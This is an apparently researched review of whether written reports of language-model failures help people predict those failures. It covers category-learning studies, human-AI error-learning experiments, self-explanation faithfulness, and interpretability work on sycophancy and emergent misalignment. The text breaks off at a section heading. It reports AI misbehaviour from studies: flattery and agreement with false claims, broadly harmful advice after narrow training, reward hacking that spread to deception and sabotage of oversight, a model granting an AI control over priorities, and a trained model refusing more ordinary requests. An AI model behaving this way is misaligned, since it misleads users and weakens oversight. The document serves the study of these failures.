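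Suppose that thickness and tilt each vary from 0 to 1 and that the discs are spread evenly over all combinations. A disc belongs to A if its thickness exceeds its tilt. Let "very thick" and "very thin" mean the top and bottom thirds of the thickness scale.

| Instruction | Correct, if followed exactly |
|---|---|
| Choose A if the stripes are thick (above 0.5) | 75% |
| Choose A if they are very thick and B if very thin; otherwise choose A if the tilt is below 0.5 | 86% |
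| Choose A if they are more thick than tilted | 100% |

The second instruction is the longest and is wrong for about one disc in seven, but a reader can check each part of it. Rosedahl and colleagues did not test an instruction of this kind, so their results do not show whether one would have raised accuracy above 80 per cent. There is also a limit to how many steps people can follow. *Within-category discontinuity interacts with verbal rule complexity in perceptual category learning* (2007) found that more complex verbal rules made rule-based categories harder to learn.

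All the students in the experiment also had 600 chances to learn from their mistakes, whereas someone who reads a failure report may have none. According to Ashby, people who sort information-integration categories without feedback almost always use a simple rule. A reader told that a model's failures are "more thick than tilted" might therefore look only at thickness.

### Similarity to earlier cases

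People can still make mistakes when they are given a perfect rule that is easy to apply. Scott Allen and Lee Brooks showed this in 1991 with pictures of imaginary animals, in work that began with Allen's thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules* (1990). They gave people a rule for sorting the animals into two categories. An animal was a "builder" if it had at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. This at-least-m-of-n rule was correct for every animal.

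After some practice, people sorted new animals. Some of these closely resembled a practice animal from the same category, and others closely resembled one from the opposite category. The rule gave a clear answer for both, but *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (2006) reports that people were faster, more accurate, or both with animals that resembled one from the correct category. Similarity to a remembered case influenced people even though they knew the rule. Regehr and Brooks found in 1993 that this happens with pictures whose features form a coherent whole.

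The same could happen to someone who uses a failure report. Suppose the report says that a model withdraws correct answers when users object, and the reader has seen several conversations in which the model politely withdrew an answer that was wrong. A new conversation with the same polite tone may look like another of these, even though the original answer was right. The reader could check the answer, but may not if the conversation seems familiar. This is only a plausible extension of the result, because transcripts differ from cartoon animals in many ways.

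Long practice may strengthen the influence of earlier cases. *On what it means to automatize a rule* (Kovacs and Ashby, 2022) reports two experiments, with about 633,000 trials in total, in which the response to a set of similar-looking pictures became automatic but the verbal rule did not. An experienced reviewer of transcripts may therefore keep citing a written rule while relying more and more on resemblance to earlier cases. This can help when the rule is incomplete, since a remembered case may include details that the rule leaves out. Adding those details could make the rule too long to use. Brooks and Hannah (2006) raise this problem for medical teaching, where a fully expanded description would become a "tome" too long for efficient communication.

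## Whether people can use written failure patterns of language models

Because Allen and Brooks invented their animals, they could give people a rule that was always right. A failure report is usually right only some of the time, and its reader has to decide whether to trust the model on a case that the writer never saw. Several studies have tested people on this task or a similar one.

### Learning a model's errors from experience

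In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how the pattern of an AI's errors affects the people who work with it. They hired online workers to play a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and a simulated AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they pressed a button to compute the answer instead. They couldn't tell by looking whether an object was defective, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

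The researchers had chosen a rule that determined when Marvin made mistakes. In one version, it failed on every small circle, whatever the colour. One worker learned to distrust it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust it on those too. She acted as if colour made no difference only after Marvin made another mistake on a small red circle.

Workers earned more when the rule was one pair of features (red and square) than when it was either of two pairs (red and square, or small and circular). They earned less when the objects had more visible features.

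The consistency of Marvin's failures also mattered. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and never on any others, and workers still improved with practice. In another version, it failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of those that did not. The share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50 per cent, although following the rule would have made them right at least 85 per cent of the time.

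If a quarter of the objects fit that last rule, it would have a precision of 0.85 and a coverage of 0.65, making it a good failure report. People apparently couldn't discover the rule from their own mistakes, so being told it might have helped them a lot, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test written descriptions. The payments may also have contributed, because accepting Marvin's verdict on an object outside the rule earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers who never trusted Marvin lost little.

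*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a similar study with a combat game. The researchers made an AI stop attacking under unusual conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood the condition could lure enemies out of that quadrant. They did better than other players, though good players may also be quicker to work out such rules. Such research remains rare, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026).

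### Lessons about photographs and exam questions

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people written patterns describing when people relied on an AI too much or too little. Their system, IntegrAI, found groups of similar cases of this kind, and a language model described each group. The system then looked for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside it that did not, and had the language model revise the description. In one example, the first description covered highways at night in any weather. After the system found a busy city street at night that seemed to match, the revised description specified that the highway was uncongested.

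In each lesson, a participant tried one case from a group and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the description, advice to use or ignore the AI on such cases, and accuracy figures for the group, and could look through more examples. The two tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an object detector and answering MMLU exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. About 50 people took part in each condition of the photograph study.

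| | Photographs | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, advice beside each case but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on photographs but made no difference on exam questions. The improvement on photographs is only modest evidence that written descriptions help, because practice may account for much of it. Another group practised with feedback on cases that Domino had selected, without reading descriptions, and reached 80.4 per cent. This was 2.2 points below the group given the lessons, a gap little larger than the standard error of the difference.

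Everyone, including the people without lessons, received a short failure report on a card. It gave the AI's accuracy on several kinds of case, including 62 per cent for photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86 per cent for those with none. These figures were true but hard to use, because a participant who could count the traffic lights did not need the AI.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons did not help with exam questions. GPT-3.5-turbo was much more accurate than the participants, and it gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer, which often indicated uncertainty. The first reason points to a problem with using the team's accuracy to measure what people learn. Suppose a reader learns that the model gets only 60 per cent of some group of questions right. If the reader would get 53 per cent right alone, the best choice is still to accept the model's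 answers, so the team's accuracy does not change even though the reader has learned something true about the model's failures.

### Failure patterns by school subject

To explain why the lessons had failed on exam questions, Stringham and colleagues first checked whether there were any failure patterns to teach. They grouped questions by existing labels, which were subjects in MMLU and educational standards in MathCAMPS, a collection of 4,900 school mathematics problems. They then looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, their cut-off for teaching.

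GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups in MathCAMPS, which contained 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2 per cent of its errors. In MMLU, all five mathematics subjects and two health subjects qualified for GPT-3.5-turbo. The two health subjects contained 36.7 per cent of its errors on health.

Patterns worth teaching therefore exist, but learning the only one for GPT-4o would give a reader no warning of almost nine tenths of its errors. Other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns. The fixed cut-off also means that fewer groups will qualify as models improve, even if their errors are just as concentrated. For example, if a model fails 2 per cent of all questions and 20 per cent of one kind, that kind has an error ratio of 0.25 and does not qualify, even though failure is ten times as common there as overall. Stringham and colleagues accept that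 highly accurate models may need a lower cut-off.

### Automatic descriptions of known patterns

Lessons can also fail because the descriptions in them are poor. Since Stringham and colleagues now knew which patterns existed, they could test whether automatic methods would find them. The language model o3-mini rated how well each generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). A method's score was the average of the highest ratings for each known pattern. In a check on one method, a person's ratings agreed closely with o3-mini's.

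| Method | What the describing model receives | GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | All failures | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | Failures and successes | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | Clusters and counterexamples | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper graphs | Failures from one cluster at a time | not tested | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

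Mapper graphs, a clustering method, had the highest score of all on MMLU mathematics but did badly on health. The lowest score, 1.33, came from D5 on GPT-4o's errors when D5 also received the model's written reasoning. Where adding the reasoning made the results worse, the descriptions tended to mention a problem's complexity or number of steps instead of its topic.

Stringham and colleagues consider a description that scores 4 detailed enough for teaching, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important. For the standard on multiplying and dividing fractions, one description that scored 4 mentioned multiplication or division with a mix of fractions and whole numbers. One that scored 2 mentioned fractions but stressed addition and subtraction, so it would have warned readers about the wrong problems. IntegrAI, which Mozannar and colleagues had used to write their lessons, never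 scored above 3.25. Poor descriptions may partly explain why their lessons on exam questions did not help.

The direct method is given only failures, yet without the written reasoning it beat D5 in six of seven comparisons. This is surprising, because successes should help a writer notice that a description is too broad. But the score counts only the best match for each known pattern and does not penalize false descriptions, so a method could score well and still give readers several wrong warnings.

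### Predictions before and after a lesson

In the last part of their study, Stringham and colleagues replaced team accuracy with a more direct measure. They showed 20 people 20 exam questions each and asked whether they would use the AI for each question, would not use it, or were uncertain. They did not have to answer the questions themselves. The participants then studied the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used for MMLU and judged the same questions again.

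Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average score rose by 0.88 standard deviations, an effect size that researchers usually consider large. People without graduate training in computer science gained 0.20 on average, and those with it gained 0.11. The results varied greatly by subject.

| Subject of the question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| No taught pattern applied | 0.00 | 0.63 |
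| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Accuracy rose in nine subjects, and the lessons named all of them except business ethics. It fell in four subjects that the lessons did not mention. Participants had learned that the model usually did well on questions "related to sociology", which they may have taken to include moral scenarios. They expected it to fail on 16 of those questions before the lesson and on only 3 afterwards. In statistics and machine learning, they may have applied a warning about mathematics and calculation too widely. The descriptions worked well when the lesson named a question's subject, but lowered accuracy when readers had to judge whether a question was similar enough to what the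 lesson described.

No group saw the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the overall improvement may come from having had time to think. Time to think can't easily explain the pattern across subjects, though, because answers changed most where the lessons gave people a reason to change them, including where that reason was mistaken. The lessons clearly influenced people, but the study can't show how much of the average gain they caused.

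The scoring method is a bigger concern. According to a caption in the paper, participants were right if they chose the correct option "based on the onboarding", which would measure how well they followed the lesson rather than how well they predicted the model's errors. Five of each person's 20 questions matched none of the taught patterns, and participants were supposed to recognise this. Nobody got any of these right before the lesson, when they had no patterns to compare them with. If the five questions counted towards the total, the rise from 0 to 0.63 on them would by itself add about 0.16 to the average score (0.63 × 5/20), which is similar to the whole reported gain.

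The participants were also unusual, since most were doctoral students in language processing or their friends. The researchers first tried paid online workers, but in a pilot with six, they trusted only two to have understood the task. People who receive a failure report at work may be more motivated than online workers, but unlike these participants, few will be able to ask the report's author what it means.

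Developers have since replaced every model in the study, so the patterns are out of date. An outdated report can do harm. In other work from 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of an AI could make a team perform worse if it made new mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one.

### Explanations that models give of themselves

A language model can also explain its own decisions, and an explanation that states a reason gives the reader a rule to apply to similar cases. Researchers test such explanations by their simulatability, which is how well they let an observer predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure it by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation:

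Simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

Normalised gain = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If an observer improves from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 30 per cent. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case that differed in one or two features. Reading the model's explanation of its first decision improved these predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The gain averaged 43 per cent for diabetes cases but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas about traffic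 accidents.

In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader of its explanation would have predicted the second decision wrongly, while the rule "GPT-5.2 spares the women" would have predicted both.

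The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. Normalised gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36 per cent to 28–33 per cent. A model's explanations of its own decisions therefore seem to contain some information that other models' explanations lack, but most of the gain does not depend on it. This is encouraging for outside testers, who have to describe a model without that information.

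The observers in this study were all AI models, but Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without seeing its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalised gain of about 5 per cent. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of roughly 700 in each condition, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

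AI judges gained much more from explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. But on the questions that people had answered, an AI judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. Large gains for AI judges are therefore weak evidence that explanations help people.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations help when they contain a criterion that applies directly to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other participants relied on a detail that had no bearing on the new answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded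 that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

The form of an explanation may also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same two researchers asked three small open models about Wikipedia passages, and an AI judge tried to predict each model's exact answer to a second question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer improved the judge's accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning improved it by 18 to 24. However, Llama's reasoning added 24 points when the judge predicted Llama and an average of 18 when it predicted the other models, so much of its value probably came from information about the passage rather than about the model. More fluent writing did not help much. Quoting the most influential sentence of a passage in a fixed template added 10 to 17 points, but having a language model turn the most influential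 part into a smooth sentence added only about 2.

### Training explanations to match behaviour

Developers usually train a model's answers and its explanations separately, so nothing in training ensures that the two agree. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) reward this agreement directly in *Self-CTRL*. They ask a model how it handles a class of requests, such as those involving discrimination, and separately give it a request of that kind. A jury of AI judges scores whether the response follows the rule the model stated. Training can then change the rule to fit the model's behaviour, the behaviour to fit the rule, or both.

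The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the stated rules. Gemini also wrote new requests that Llama should refuse according to those rules, and the researchers measured how often Llama did.

| Training | Normalised gain | Refused when the rule required it | Successful attacks on a safety test |
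|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Changes rules | 0.81 | 92% | not given here |
| Changes behaviour | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |
| Changes both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |

Before training, the model's rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse. After training that changed only the rules, Gemini made about 80% fewer errors with them than without them. This is a far larger gain than Mayne and colleagues found for untrained explanations, although the tasks are different and no people took part.

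A rule can be predictive without helping readers learn what they want to know. Early versions of the training often produced the rule "be safe" for every situation. That rule is hard to contradict, but readers can't use it to predict whether a model will refuse. Pres and colleagues prevented this by asking for specific conditions and using judges with different ethical views, who would disagree about a vague rule.

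A subtler weakness of the trained rules was that they could leave out the topic the model was asked about. When asked how it handled requests about human control over AI, the model answered that it would not give instructions for hacking credit cards or harming people. It then wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. This did not break the rule, because the rule no longer mentioned AI control. An attentive reader could infer from the omission that the model would comply, but the rule contained no explicit warning.

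Changing a model's behaviour instead could make its failures easier to describe. Bansal and colleagues recommended that developers favour models with simple, consistent errors, even if they are slightly less accurate. Pres and colleagues warn that their training may also reduce performance by discouraging strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. General knowledge barely changed in their tests, but the model trained to follow its rules refused 10 per cent of ordinary requests, up from 1 per cent before training. The training also rewards agreement between the rules and the model's behaviour only in the sampled cases, so the rules could omit a rare failure even if they fit everything else well.

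## Whether a named misbehaviour is one thing inside the model

A rule can describe a model's behaviour accurately without revealing its cause, and two behaviours that share a name may have different causes. "Sycophancy", for example, can mean agreeing with false claims or flattering the user. If these have a common cause, training a model to stop agreeing with false claims should also make it flatter less. If they have separate causes, the model may flatter as much as before, and a report that it is "less sycophantic" could lead readers to trust its inflated praise. Researchers look for common causes by comparing a model's activations during each behaviour, then altering the activations to see which behaviours change.

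### Finding a direction and steering along it

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces new activations for every token. To find the direction for a behaviour, researchers collect replies that show it and similar replies that don't. They record the activations at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

w = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

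Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and flattering replies averaged (3, 1) while plain ones averaged (1, 1). Then w is (2, 0). To score a new reply, researchers multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in w and add the results. A reply with activation (2.5, 4) scores 5, and one with (1, 4) scores 2. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

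A high score shows only that the activations tend to differ when the behaviour occurs. If the flattering examples were also longer, w would partly reflect length. Steering is a test of whether the direction affects what the model does. Researchers add a multiple of w while the model is writing:

New activation = old activation + α × w

If the direction affects flattery, a positive α should produce more of it and a negative α less. Researchers can also ablate the direction, which means removing the part of each activation that lies along w. They compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

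### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to three behaviours. Agreeing with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with one who says 6 is genuine agreement. Telling the user "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise, whatever the answer. The study used sums and simple factual questions, and kept only those that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that errors caused by ignorance would not be counted as sycophancy.

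In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions in every layer. Steering along each direction mostly changed the behaviour it came from. The table gives the average changes over all layers, in percentage points.

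| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
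| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation was less clear in longer conversations, where a simulated user kept pressing a false belief. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering made the model change its position more often, by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals per conversation).

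Directions at right angles can also share a component. Suppose one number in an activation records whether the model is agreeing, and another records whether its answer is correct. Genuine agreement would lie at (1, 1) and sycophantic agreement at (1, −1). These are at right angles, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, yet both contain the same agreement signal. Steering along (1, −1) would encourage agreement with false claims. It would leave agreement with true claims about the same, because the push towards agreeing and the push towards a wrong answer would cancel out. The results for agreement fit this account as well as they fit two separate mechanisms, and Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

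The case for treating praise as separate is stronger, although the researchers had no realistic test of praise. They also looked only for linear directions and studied only two forms of sycophancy. Their results therefore show that sycophancy has at least two parts that developers can change separately, but not how many parts it has in total.

### Reasons for agreeing

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, classify agreement by whether its apparent motive is warmth, a wish for approval, or avoidance of conflict. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, each with an instruction to adopt one of these three attitudes or a neutral one. From layer 14 onward, a simple classifier always identified the instructed attitude from the activations. GPT-4o-mini, judging from the text alone, chose correctly among five conditions 57.8 per cent of the time overall,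 but only 18.7 per cent of the time for conflict avoidance, no better than guessing.

The model had just read different instructions for each attitude, which makes the perfect score less impressive. When the researchers left out the instructions and used only the situations to induce each attitude, a classifier still reached 96.7 per cent. But the situations were worded differently, and the researchers accept that the classifier may have picked up on the wording.

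The same experiments are also fairly good evidence that the three modes share a common core. All three had the same dominant direction and differed only in weaker ones. They also relied largely on the same attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two modes, and none was specific to either of those two.

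Adding a mode's main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the shift for approval-seeking, 86 per cent for warmth and 40 per cent for conflict avoidance. Removing those directions had less than 7 per cent of the effect of blanking out the whole layer, so the model could evidently produce the behaviour without them. Jain, Yost and Abdullah studied only one model and did not try to steer it from one mode to another.

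### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Stronger evidence for a common core comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful examples from one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Experts they surveyed before publishing had not expected this result.

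Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced clearer cases in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The models then gave misaligned answers to general questions, and one recommended a pyramid scheme. Up to 40 per cent of their answers to such questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent for the best earlier example in an open model.

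A model could fit the medical examples by learning to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why it doesn't. An earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they forced a model to learn this narrow solution. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad, and with less bad data it learned neither kind of misbehaviour well. They then added a penalty for behaving differently from the original model on other subjects:

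Training loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × divergence from the original model elsewhere

With a large λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, the model could look equally narrow, but it became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes from training. It had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show in the model's answers before the scaling.

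The researchers compared the two solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled each solution's learned changes up and down and measured the loss on the medical examples. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller changes.
- **Stability.** They replaced the learned numbers x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. This keeps the overall size the same while mixing in more noise as ε grows. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution.
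- **Further training.** They removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, which turned back into the general one.

A model can fit bad medical advice better by learning to be bad at everything than by learning to be bad only at medicine. In the discussion of the update, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow solution needs a test for whether a question is medical, and that rare mistakes in this test add a lot to the training loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the desired answer. Suppose the general solution always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90, for an average loss of 0.105. The narrow one gives it 0.95 on 99 questions but mistakes the hundredth for a non-medical question and gives it 0.001. Its average loss is higher, at 0.120, even though it did better on 99 of the 100 questions.

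This explanation is still a hypothesis, and it assumes that the model has a single way of being bad across all domains. Another commenter asked why bad medical advice and bad political opinions should be connected inside the model. A plausible answer from the discussion is that characters in the training text who give bad medical advice often hold bad political opinions too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried several training schedules and found no strong alternative that fitted the narrow data equally well while causing less broad harm.

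### What counts as broad

In the forum discussion of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Peter Johnson objected that the misalignment was not broad in any meaningful sense. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions, but to only 5.7 per cent of a set fixed in advance. The newer models misbehaved much more often, but their training data consisted of requests for advice, as did many of the test questions. Johnson thinks it is a short step from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice, and that misalignment spreads to related material as any other concept would.

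Soligo replied that the dispute seemed to be about definitions. She and her colleagues define domains by subject matter and consider it a large step from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that a user murder her husband. She also pointed to work at OpenAI in which training on reward hacking led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, a result that is harder to dismiss as one kind of advice.

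How far the effect spreads is partly a matter of definition, but researchers can also measure it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks with the same content, and made similar changes to other datasets. These changes cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average, so the format of the data matters as well as its subject. The researchers also measured the distance from each of 822 test prompts to the training data in the original model's activations. Prompts farther from the training data produced less harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlation from averages for groups of prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well.

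These results support much of Johnson's objection, but they don't show that the effect is narrow. A model that gives harmful answers less often as prompts become less familiar can still give them on many subjects. The usual tests may also overcount misalignment. *We Need a Better Way to Evaluate Emergent Misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) reports that the standard method flagged models trained on harmless data.

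### How far a common core reaches

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a common core in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. He had the model read the same reply twice, once with the speaker described beforehand as reckless and once as careful, and recorded the difference in activations. The resulting directions overlapped strongly across four subjects. When he removed them throughout training on harmful data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

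This is direct evidence that a few directions can cause misbehaviour on many subjects. It is weaker evidence about why the effects of narrow training spread, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Removing them may just have prevented the model from learning from the harmful examples.

Li, Dai and colleagues found that the core did not extend to every kind of training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medically trained model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 per cent. If both kinds of training had worked through one core, removing either direction should have reduced misaligned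 answers.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found a similar mixture of common and separate effects in behaviour. They trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each kind, they calculated how much of the possible increase had occurred:

Shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

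If a model deceives in 50 per cent of cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.4. The usual single misalignment score tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But among pairs of trained models with identical scores, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Some of these pairs may involve different original models, in which the same core could produce different behaviour, but the single score is still a poor guide to what a particular model will do.

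Some apparent regularities also depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences in response length. It also reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

### Short labels and graded directions

When a common core exists, a short label can be a better failure report than a list of situations. A tester who saw the medically trained model recommend a pyramid scheme and a murder might report only those two subjects, and readers would then trust the model on all others. The label "Often gives harmful answers to open-ended questions, whatever the subject" would cover far more of the failures. In the research update, the model was misaligned on about 40 per cent of general questions, so this description would have a precision of about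 0.40 on similar questions. No rule about topics would do as well, because the failures aren't confined to particular topics.

By contrast, the separate directions for agreement and praise are a reason not to use "sycophantic" as a single label when reporting a repair.

A direction gives every reply a score but no cut-off. Any two groups of replies with different averages have a direction between them, even if the groups are arbitrary. A family-resemblance category can have one too. Suppose the criterion is "at least 5 of 9" features, and each feature has its own number in the activation, 1 if present and 0 if absent. If all combinations are equally common, the difference between the averages gives every feature the same weight, so the score rises with the number of features present. The direction then separates members from non-members perfectly, although no single feature is shared by all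 members. The cut-off at five comes from the criterion, and the direction would look the same if membership were a matter of degree.

### Telling a core from a chain

Behaviours with one name could also form a chain, in which each shares something with the next but the ends share nothing. Steering along a direction computed from all of them together cannot rule this out. Suppose three behaviours depend on four internal features:

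| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Behaviour C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three added together | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A and C have a cosine similarity of zero. But the combined direction has a similarity of 0.67 with each of them and 0.89 with B, so steering along it could change all three behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with one direction even though the behaviour has separable parts.

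A better experiment would find a direction for each behaviour separately, using examples matched for subject and format. Researchers would then remove only what A and B share and measure C. C should weaken if all three behaviours have a common core, but stay the same if they form a chain, because A and B would then share feature 2, which C does not depend on. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of any change comes from removing directions at all. Researchers would also add the shared part to an unmodified model, since a model may compensate for what they remove, as Gemma did.

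Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, came close to this design with three versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Three of the five most influential attention heads were the same in every version. Replacing the output of these three heads in one version with the output from another recovered between 59 and 119 per cent of the heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned replies. However, they tested only nine prompts, and all three versions learned from bad advice, so models that became misaligned through other kinds of training might not share these heads.

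The comparisons by Li, Dai and colleagues cover more varied training and look more like a chain. In a larger Qwen model, the direction from training on bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction from unpopular aesthetic tastes, 0.46 with that from medical advice rewritten as code, and −0.12 with that from aesthetic tastes rewritten as code. But similarities alone do not show what causes the behaviour. A more decisive test would be to find what the medical and financial versions of a model share, remove it from a version trained on insecure code, and see whether that version misbehaves less.

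## What written failure reports can carry, and what examples and detectors add

Developers and regulators often have to act on a failure before anyone knows whether its cases share an underlying feature. If no simple rule fits, they can use a list of criteria, labelled examples, a program that detects the behaviour, or the transcripts themselves. A recent Anthropic report helps show how much a short description can convey, because it left out a similar incident that other researchers then investigated in detail.

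### Four incidents and two names

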